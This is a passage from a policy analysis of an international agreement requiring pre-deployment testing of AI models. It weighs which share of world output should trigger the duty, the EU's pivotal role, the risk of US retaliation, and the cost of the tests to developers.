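Four of the 13 belong to the EU, and its single market makes it hard for one member to exclude a product that the others admit. The president of the European Commission also supports the Call, so the natural partner is the EU as a whole. Counting all EU members raises the share to about 25%. Britain, India and Japan, which did not support the Call at its launch, each produce between 3% and 4%. The United States produces about 26% and China about 17%.

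| Share needed to start | Who would have to join the EU and the nine other countries |
|---|---|
| 20% | Nobody |
| 30% | Any two of Britain, India and Japan, or either superpower |
| One third | Britain, India and Japan together, or either superpower |
| 50% | The United States, or China together with Britain, India and Japan |

A threshold of 30% of world output seems best. At 20%, the duty would start at once, so the condition would not reassure governments afraid to go first. At one third, Britain, India and Japan could each block the start if the United States and China stayed out. At 50%, the duty could start without those two countries only if members produced nearly nine tenths of the rest of the world's output.

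The EU is pivotal at a threshold of 30%, because without its other members the 13 countries would reach only about 28%, even if Britain, France, India and Japan all joined. The measure of output also matters. If negotiators adjusted output for price differences between countries, the EU and the nine others would start at about 20%, India would count for more than 8%, and Britain and Japan together would no longer be enough to reach 30%. India would then have a veto unless a superpower joined, so negotiators should choose the measure before they choose the threshold.

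The rule would probably be strong enough to influence developers. With Britain and Japan, members would produce about 32% of world output. The hypothetical company in the discussion of market access has $20 billion in revenue and a 40% margin. If its sales were distributed in proportion to output, it would make about $2.6 billion a year in profit from member countries. A $50 million test would take about 2% of that profit.

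The most serious objection is that the United States might retaliate. If the duty lapsed whenever the members' share fell below 30%, the United States could end it for everyone by threatening Japan with tariffs until it left. The agreement should therefore lapse only below a lower share, such as 25%, so that it would survive the loss of either Britain or Japan. Members would also need to name the institutes whose tests they accept and recognize one another's results.

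Neither the United States nor China could veto a rule of this kind taking effect, and companies would face penalties for ignoring it. But like the EU's AI Act, it would do little to control open-weight models or models that developers use only internally.
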